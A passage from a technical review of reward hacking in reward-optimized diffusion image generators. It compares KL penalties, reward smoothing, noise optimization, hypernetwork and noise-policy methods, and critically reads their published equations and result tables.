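where each $\epsilon$ is a network's noise estimate. They criticize this penalty for treating all steps alike when early steps need the most protection. But they also computed its gradient only through the steps used for the reward, which in these experiments meant the last one. The penalty therefore did not directly protect the early steps, and a version that did might have kept more variety.

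One of their diversity measures has a blind spot that matters here. Spectral distance compares the eigenvalues of the feature covariance for two sets of images:

$$\sum_i \big(\lambda_i^{(1)} - \lambda_i^{(2)}\big)^2 .$$

(These $\lambda_i$ are unrelated to the weight on the score.) Adding the same vector to every image's features leaves the covariance unchanged. Jena and colleagues want this property because a deliberate change of style should not count as lost diversity. But it also means the measure can miss a glossy look shared by all the images.

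As a remedy, AIG has the same limitation. The fine-tuned model controls the last steps, so any color or texture it has learned to exaggerate can return in those steps. Jena and colleagues also note that the method assumes a high-scoring version exists near each composition the base model produces. This assumption is plausible for changes of style but often false when the prompt requires a different number or arrangement of objects.

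### What a KL penalty can prevent

Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium with a policy-gradient method that uses a learned network to predict the final score from each noisy image. They report that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but that runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking when they reached similar scores. Liu and colleagues also found that KL penalties and tighter clipping delayed hacking. Both groups based these findings on inspecting their runs and did not publish a measure of hacking at matched scores.

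Among all distributions with the same expected score, the reward-tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. A well-optimized KL penalty should therefore prevent changes that don't raise the score, such as always returning the same one of many equally high-scoring compositions. Changes that the scorer rewards will remain, so if images with people score higher, the tilted distribution will also contain more people. Gao and colleagues saw a similar limit in language models, where a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

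Choosing the penalty's weight also takes a lot of compute. In Jena and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 1.4 looked best at $\beta = 0.1$ and broke down at $\beta = 10$, while SDXL still produced high-quality images at $\beta = 10$. Each setting required a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

Liang and colleagues recommend training on several rewards. When they added HPSv2.1 to GenEval, the images kept the requested objects and regained their backgrounds. Reward hacking still appeared if training continued long enough, so they also recommend stopping early.

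Part of the benefit of combining rewards may come from optimizing each one less. In the three-reward experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the HPSv2.1 score reached 0.313, compared with 0.364 when it was the only target, and the GenEval score reached 0.924 instead of 0.976. Weaker optimization alone can't easily explain why the backgrounds returned, because Liang and colleagues saw them disappear very early in GenEval-only training.

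### Changing the reward signal

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack in which the generator learns small changes that raise the score without improving the image. They replace each image's score with the lowest score nearby:

$$\tilde r(x, c) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta, c) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\|\nabla_x r\|},\; c\right).$$

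A narrow peak in the score then loses its value because there are low scores nearby. The method also looks for the worst small change to the generator's weights. Neither part requires retraining the scorer, and Kim and Sim report improvements when adding them to ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp and a related method.

They tested the idea by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT. Over the run, sharpness, the average drop from $r$ to $\tilde r$, correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because if sharpness rises steadily during training while the other scores fall, the correlation will be strong even if neither causes the other.

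The formula also shows which exploits flattening can address. For small $\rho$,

$$\tilde r(x, c) \approx r(x, c) - \rho\, \|\nabla_x r(x, c)\|.$$

This penalizes steep slopes. If a scorer's rating rises gently and evenly with saturation, the penalty is the same everywhere and training still moves toward garish color. Penalizing steep slopes should therefore work better against faint noise patterns than against gloss, unrequested people or empty backgrounds.

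SRPO (2025) instead targets the scorer's general taste. It scores the same image under two versions of the prompt, one with a desirable description added and one with an undesirable description:

$$r_{\text{rel}}(x, c) = r(x, c^{+}) - r(x, c^{-}).$$

Su and colleagues split the score into a part that depends only on the image and a part that measures how well the image matches the prompt, which shows why this could help. The image-only part appears in both terms and cancels, so a gloss that raises the score under every prompt brings no benefit. A picture gains only by fitting "realistic" better than, say, "computer-generated". Training can still push that contrast too far, and someone has to choose the contrasting words.

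SRPO backpropagates through the scorer but avoids the blurred predictions of one-step guidance. It adds known noise to a finished image, then uses that noise to recover a clean image, even from a high noise level.

In Chen and colleagues' table, SRPO kept more variety than DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO. But its HPSv2.1 score fell below that of FLUX without fine-tuning, and it trained for the recommended 20 steps while the other two ran for 300. The table therefore doesn't show that relative rewards preserve variety at an equal score. Since SRPO isn't designed to maximize the ordinary HPSv2.1 score, comparing variety at equal performance would need a different measure, such as human preference.

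D²-Align offers a better-matched comparison. It reached 0.343 on HPSv2.1, the same as Flow-GRPO trained with the CLIP score, and had almost twice the style coverage. It learns a vector $b$ and shifts the prompt's vector $e$ along it before scoring. If $b$ is small and at right angles to $e$, the published settings give approximately

$$r_{\text{guided}}(x, c) \approx E_{\text{img}}(x) \cdot (e + 2b).$$

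Chen and colleagues describe $b$ as a correction for the scorer's bias. But they train it to raise the guided score of images from frozen FLUX, so it should point toward features those images share. The second stage would then reward the generator for keeping FLUX's usual look, much as a penalty for departing from FLUX would. That could explain why less variety was lost, though not why style coverage rose above FLUX's own level.

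### Are gradient-based methods easier to hack?

Hong and colleagues trace one side of this dispute to *Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), which hypothesized that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than policy-gradient methods because they have direct access to the scorer's gradient.

There is a good reason to expect this for very fine patterns. Recall the scorer with an added ripple, $0.01 \sin(1000\, v \cdot x)$, which hardly changes any score but can add 10 to the gradient. If the sampler's final image is $\mu + s\varepsilon$, a policy gradient follows the average score over the noise. Averaging reduces the ripple's largest slope to

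$$10\, e^{-(1000 s)^2/2},$$

which is about 0.1 for $s = 0.003$. Direct backpropagation gets the full slope at each image, although averaging over many images will also cancel patterns that don't help consistently.

This protection does not extend to broad preferences. Policy-gradient training reinforces gloss, people or plain backgrounds if images with them tend to score higher. Later evidence shows this happening. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO lost variety on FLUX, a Flow-GRPO variant added people on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and Hong and colleagues' reinforcement learning produced artifacts under all four rewards.

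None of these studies settles which family is worse, because none compares them with the same generator and scorer, without corrections, at the same score. Liu and colleagues used both families with their latent scorer and saw no obvious hacking in 150 steps of ReFL, but the policy-gradient failures they show came at step 780. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, D²-Align used direct backpropagation and kept more variety than Flow-GRPO at an equal HPSv2.1 score, but it had a modified reward. The 2024 hypothesis remains plausible for faint adversarial patterns but has little support as a general ranking of the two families.

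## Inference-time optimization and fine-tuning compared

Before choosing between policy gradients and the scorer's own gradient, developers have to decide whether to change the generator's weights or leave them alone and optimize each image during generation. In their exact forms, fine-tuning and inference-time optimization produce the same distribution of images.

### One target, two routes

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty of weight $1/\lambda$ has the reward-tilted distribution as its optimum. Exact guidance leads to the same distribution. To see why, take images from the tilt and add noise to them, as in ordinary diffusion training. Their density at noise level $t$ is

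$$p_t^\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\int p(x_0)\,e^{\lambda r(x_0)}\,p(x_t = x \mid x_0)\,dx_0 = \frac{p_t(x)\,h_t(x)}{Z}, \qquad h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t = x\big].$$

The gradient of its logarithm is $\nabla \log p_t + \nabla \log h_t$, which is the base model's gradient plus exact guidance. A denoiser trained on the tilted images would learn this sum. In terms of the estimated clean image,

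$$D_t^\lambda(x) = D_t(x) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{a_t}\,\nabla \log h_t(x).$$

A perfectly fine-tuned network is therefore the base network with the guidance term built into its weights. Starting from ordinary noise is exact only if the noise schedule leaves no trace of the image at the first sampling step. Shin and colleagues' result on reweighted starting noise implies that a trained noise distribution can also have this target.

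In practice, the two methods approximate the exact guidance term differently. Guidance replaces an average over finished images with a guess. Fine-tuning must represent the term with a finite network, trained on a limited set of prompts and usually with a rough estimate of the KL divergence.

AlignProp, DRaFT and plain noise optimization drop the shared target and maximize only the score, but their results can still differ. An ideally fine-tuned generator would return the same top-scoring image every time, whereas noise optimization may climb to a different nearby peak from each seed. Tang and colleagues show this with a small generator of points on a ring and a score with many peaks. After 100 gradient steps, the points had gathered around various local peaks.

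### Individual flaws and shared shortcuts

*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* includes a calculation that helps explain which scorer errors each approach can exploit. The paper's method, LeNO, trains a network to correct the starting noise. The calculation compares correcting each noise vector separately with applying the same correction to all of them.

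Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the noise, and let a correction $\mu$ cost $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\mu\|^2$. For small corrections, the net gain is about $g \cdot \mu - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\mu\|^2$. The best separate correction is $g(z)/\alpha$, and the best shared one is $\mathbb{E}[g]/\alpha$. Their average gains are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}{2\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{2\alpha}.$$

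Suppose every gradient has a common part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3, and the individual parts average to zero. Separate corrections then gain $5/\alpha$, while the shared correction gains only $0.5/\alpha$.

Any extra gain from inference-time optimization would come from tailoring the correction to each image if the scorer is accurate, but some of it can come from exploiting scoring errors specific to one image if the scorer is flawed. For example, a patch of texture might raise the score of one image and no other. Fine-tuning learns a shared correction, so it can exploit only errors common to many images, such as a tendency to overrate gloss, but it then adds gloss to all of them.

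Real fine-tuning falls between these extremes because the network receives the noisy image and the prompt and can respond to both. LeNO's network kept improving when it received the actual noise, but it improved only briefly before leveling off when it received the same dummy noise every time.

The two approaches also differ in when they can stop. Noise optimization can stop at a different step for each image, such as step 10 for one and step 50 for another, while a fine-tuned checkpoint has the same stopping point for every prompt. A training run long enough to improve landscapes may therefore already have made portraits worse. But developers choose the checkpoint's stopping point only once and can examine many images first.

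### Similar scores, different pictures

Tang and colleagues compared both approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic predictor as the target.

| Method | What changes | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | Nothing | 5.37 |
| Loss-guided diffusion | Each denoising step | 5.34 or 5.22, depending on settings |
| Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), 1 minute | Noise | 5.75 |
| Best-of-N, 10 minutes | Choice of noise | 6.53 |
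| DDPO | Weights | 7.18 |
| DNO, 3 minutes | Noise | 7.20 |
| DNO, 5 minutes | Noise | 8.59 |
| AlignProp | Weights | 8.94 |

The table supports Tang and colleagues' argument that a frozen generator can reach scores comparable to those of fine-tuned ones. It doesn't show which method is best, because the ranking depends on when each run stops. DNO scores below DDPO after one minute and well above it after five. A high score also doesn't guarantee a better picture. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o preferred the unoptimized image to DNO's more than half the time.

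DDPO and three-minute DNO have nearly equal scores, so a human comparison of their images would be especially informative, but Tang and colleagues did not report one. Zhai and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They compared MIRA, their noise optimizer with an added penalty, against fine-tuned models and against DNO. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image.

| MIRA compared with | Aesthetic, one animal | Aesthetic, two animals | Aesthetic, animal and object | Brightness, one animal | Darkness, one animal |
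|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 60.0% | 57.6% | 54.9% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 62.2% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| DNO | 80.0% | 77.3% | 68.1% | 77.8% | 64.4% |

The three aesthetic results against DDPO have standard errors of five to six points, so the second and third are compatible with an even split. Together, the three modestly favor MIRA. Diffusion-DPO usually learns from a fixed set of human choices without a scorer. If Zhai and colleagues used it that way, its poor results on brightness and darkness may only mean that it was never trained for them.

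MIRA's lead over DDPO also doesn't show that inference-time methods are better in general. MIRA barely raises the aesthetic score, so its advantage may come from optimizing less. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the single-animal results imply that GPT-4o would choose DDPO over DNO about 73 percent of the time when the target is the aesthetic score, but only 27 percent of the time when it is darkness. These estimates are rough, and the judging instructions penalized vivid color, but they suggest that the better approach depends on which score is being optimized.

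### A comparison at equal scores

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, come closer to a fair test. Their method, FAV, changes the generator's weights but aims at the reward-tilted distribution instead of the highest possible score. In each round, it takes a batch of generated images and computes where each image $x$ should move:

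$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[k(x',x)\big(\nabla \log p(x') + \lambda \nabla r(x')\big) + \nabla_{x'} k(x',x)\Big].$$

Here $x'$ is another generated image, and $k$ is near 1 for similar images and near 0 for different ones. The first term pulls images toward the base model's usual output, the second raises their scores, and the third pushes similar images apart. The generator then learns to produce the moved images directly.

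Few-step generators do not generally provide $\nabla \log p$, so FAV estimates it from a sample of base images. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate can be inaccurate in high dimensions, and they reduce the problem by comparing images in a pretrained encoder's feature space.

They tested FAV on iMeanFlow, a fast generator of ImageNet classes, with the aesthetic predictor as the target.

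| Method | What changes | Aesthetic (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | DreamSim variety | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMeanFlow alone | Nothing | 4.80 | 0.261 | – | 0.83 | – |
| Best-of-256 | Choice of noise | 5.68 | 0.262 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 28.6 |
| ReNO, 50 rounds | Noise | 6.52 | 0.260 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 17.9 |
| DRaFT | Weights | 6.58 | 0.250 | – | 0.55 | – |
| FAV | Weights | 6.61 | 0.260 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

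ReNO, DRaFT and FAV reached nearly the same target score, but DRaFT lost a third of the variety and clearly lowered HPSv2, while ReNO and FAV avoided most of these losses. Weight changes alone cannot explain DRaFT's losses, because FAV also changed the weights. A more likely cause is that nothing pulled DRaFT back toward the base distribution. FAV also beat DRaFT on three other generators, although on StyleGAN-XL it kept only slightly more variety (0.70 versus 0.67).

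None of this shows that raising the aesthetic score by 1.8 points improved the pictures. HPSv2 scores fell slightly even with ReNO and FAV. FAV also had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues trained and tested it on the same 32 ImageNet classes, whereas ReNO needs no training.

### HyperAlign: weight changes for each image

*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to make small changes to the generator's weights. At each step, the hypernetwork takes the prompt, the current noisy image and the time step, and outputs these changes as LoRA weights. The steering can therefore adapt to each image, as in gradient guidance, but without computing the scorer's gradient during generation. Faster versions produce the weights only once or at a few selected steps.

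Training raises the HPSv2 score of the estimated clean image. It also includes an ordinary denoising loss on images that people preferred in existing datasets, to keep the generator's outputs close to them.

Xie and colleagues compared HyperAlign on FLUX with the guidance method DyMO, best-of-20, and two policy-gradient methods. DyMO is designed to preserve prompt content early in the run and raises preference scores later.

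| Method | Seconds per image | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX alone | 15 | 0.307 | 22.26 | 1.02 | 0.265 |
| Best-of-20 | 300 | 0.311 | 22.26 | 1.12 | 0.267 |
| DyMO | 300 | 0.300 | 21.74 | 1.06 | 0.271 |
| DanceGRPO | 15 | 0.353 | 22.08 | 1.14 | 0.234 |
| MixGRPO | 15 | 0.346 | 22.25 | 1.24 | 0.250 |
| HyperAlign, every step | 20 | 0.361 | 22.37 | 1.25 | 0.260 |

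Xie and colleagues argue that inference-time methods tend to optimize too little and that fine-tuning risks optimizing too much, and these results are consistent with this. Best-of-20 and DyMO either barely changed the target score or lowered it, but both slightly improved CLIPScore. DanceGRPO and MixGRPO raised the target score substantially but lowered CLIPScore.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DyMO and DanceGRPO reached almost the same HPSv2 score, 0.294 and 0.293. DyMO had a higher PickScore, and the gap predicts that its images would be preferred 68 percent of the time. It also had a higher CLIPScore, 0.290 compared with 0.275, but part of its objective specifically protects prompt content. DyMO took 162 seconds per image, while DanceGRPO took 3. The study's comparison with DAS is less reliable. DAS scored below unoptimized Stable Diffusion on all five measures, including the one it was optimizing,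 which contradicts earlier tests and suggests unsuitable settings.

HyperAlign improves FLUX mainly on HPSv2. Its PickScore gain of 0.11 predicts that only 53 percent of people would choose its image over FLUX's. But in a study with 100 participants and 100 prompts, people preferred HyperAlign's images to those of four rival methods.

In one test, Xie and colleagues optimized HyperAlign strongly enough to expose reward hacking. When they trained it on HPSv2 alone with Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 rose to 0.313, compared with 0.296 for the full method. But CLIPScore fell from the base model's 0.275 to 0.250, and PickScore from 20.66 to 20.43. Adapting the weights to each image therefore did not prevent reward hacking, and most of the protection in the full method came from the preferred images.

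PickScore is also a weaker check here because the default version learned from images in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. That version reached a PickScore of 22.01, compared with 21.24 when preferred images came from another collection. The lower score is still above the base model's, but the difference suggests that part of the larger gain came from the shared data.

Across 50 seeds per prompt, HyperAlign kept 92 percent of FLUX's variety, measured by LPIPS. The policy-gradient methods kept less, with 87 percent for DanceGRPO and 72 percent for MixGRPO.

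### NPO: a trained source of noise

Noise Policy Optimization (NPO), from Shin and colleagues, trains a small flow model that turns ordinary noise into noise more likely to produce high-scoring images. The image generator remains frozen. NPO needs only score values, not the scorer's gradient.

On SD-Turbo, NPO raised the aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.46 and took 0.15 seconds per image. ReNO reached 6.52 in 2.42 seconds, and best-of-32 reached 6.57 in 2.51 seconds. NPO thus achieved most of the gain of either method in a small fraction of the time.

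Shin and colleagues also compared it with Flow-GRPO on a four-step version of SANA-Sprint, a fast text-to-image generator. They trained separate models for the aesthetic score and for compressibility, measured as the negative of the compressed file size.

| Method | Aesthetic (target) | ImageReward | LPIPS variety | Compressibility (target) | ImageReward | LPIPS variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
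| SANA-Sprint alone | 6.18 | 0.98 | 0.63 | −0.515 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Flow-GRPO | 6.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.111 | −2.00 | 0.11 |
| NPO | 6.54 | 1.03 | 0.66 | −0.185 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

NPO appears safe with the aesthetic target, where both held-out measures rose, but not with the compressibility target. There it lost half the variety, and judging by the drop in ImageReward, only 34 percent of people would choose its image over the original. Even a frozen generator can produce plain, repetitive images if the noise network favors the noise that leads to them.

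Flow-GRPO did much more damage, but it also reached higher target scores. To train it, Shin and colleagues had to add noise to the few-step generator's sampling, which may have put Flow-GRPO at a disadvantage. But when they varied the strength of the penalties for the aesthetic target, NPO still offered a better trade-off.

### LeNO: small corrections to the noise

LeNO starts with an ordinary noise vector $z$. A trained network predicts a correction $\mu(z,c)$, and LeNO computes

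$$z' = \|z\|\,\frac{z + \eta\,\mu(z,c) + \sigma\varepsilon}{\|z + \eta\,\mu(z,c) + \sigma\varepsilon\|}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

This keeps the original length but changes the direction. Without the predicted correction, the result would still be ordinary Gaussian noise. The distribution $q$ of corrected noise therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) \le \frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(z,c)\|^2,$$

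and LeNO penalizes the right-hand side during training. Passing both noise distributions through the same frozen generator cannot increase their KL divergence, so the bound also holds for the images.

The paper tests LeNO for over-optimization on SDXL-Turbo with 100 held-out prompts and eight seeds per prompt. After 800 training steps with the aesthetic predictor as the target, the images kept 99.2 percent of their LPIPS variety and 99.7 percent of their DINO variety. Two general measures of image quality rose, as did PickScore and ImageReward.

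These results rule out severe damage only at the low level of optimization tested. In the comparison across scorers, the target score rose by only 0.06, from 6.12 to 6.18, while five minutes of DNO gained 3.2 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The paper concludes that LeNO "does not exploit idiosyncrasies of a single reward model", but this is too strong, because a method that barely raises the score has little opportunity to exploit it.

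The tests with other targets are somewhat more demanding. Optimizing for PickScore raised it by 0.47, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 62 percent, and also improved ImageReward. When LeNO instead optimized four scorers together on SANA-Sprint, the score on GenEval, an independent benchmark, rose from 0.67 to 0.70, which is better evidence of a real but modest improvement.

LeNO can also generate candidates for best-of-N. The best of 50 corrected images reached an ImageReward of 1.44 with 100 network evaluations, while ordinary best-of-N reached 1.20 with 800. The paper does not report variety or general image quality for this combination, even though its higher scores would make reward hacking easier to detect.

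### Cost, coverage and failure

Training takes more compute at the start but can quickly save compute overall. HyperAlign needed eight GPU-hours of training for Stable Diffusion 1.5, about the time needed to generate 178 images with DyMO. Training a network therefore makes sense for a service that generates thousands of images for the same goal, but there is little reason to do it for someone who wants ten images for an unusual goal.

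Failures in noise optimization can be visible within a single run, because a user can compare the latest image with the first one from the same seed and see, for example, that a black duck has turned white. A fine-tuned model's images may each look fine, and the problem may become obvious only when someone views many portraits side by side and sees the same face in them. Developers can look for such patterns before releasing the model, but nobody can inspect in advance every image that a user will later optimize.

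| Approach | Cost per image | New prompts | Visibility of failure | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | Backpropagation at each guided step | No training, but guidance strength may need adjustment | Visible when compared with the unguided image from the same seed | Generate again without guidance |
| Noise optimization | Seconds to minutes | No training, but the stopping point may vary | Often visible during the run, but may differ from image to image | Return to an earlier image |
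| Reward fine-tuning | Usually no extra cost after training | Depends on how well training generalizes | Repeated faults and shared styles may appear only across many images | Restore the base weights, or remove separate LoRA weights |
| NPO and LeNO | Usually well under a second extra on fast generators | Depends on how well the noise network generalizes | Lost variety may appear only across seeds and prompts | Use ordinary noise |
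| HyperAlign | Up to two extra seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and five on FLUX | Depends on how well the hypernetwork generalizes | May vary with the prompt, so tests need varied prompts | Switch off the hypernetwork |

Only someone who still has the base weights can easily reverse fine-tuning. If a developer merges the LoRA weights into the generator and distributes only the result, users cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning against the scorer from the base model's original behavior.
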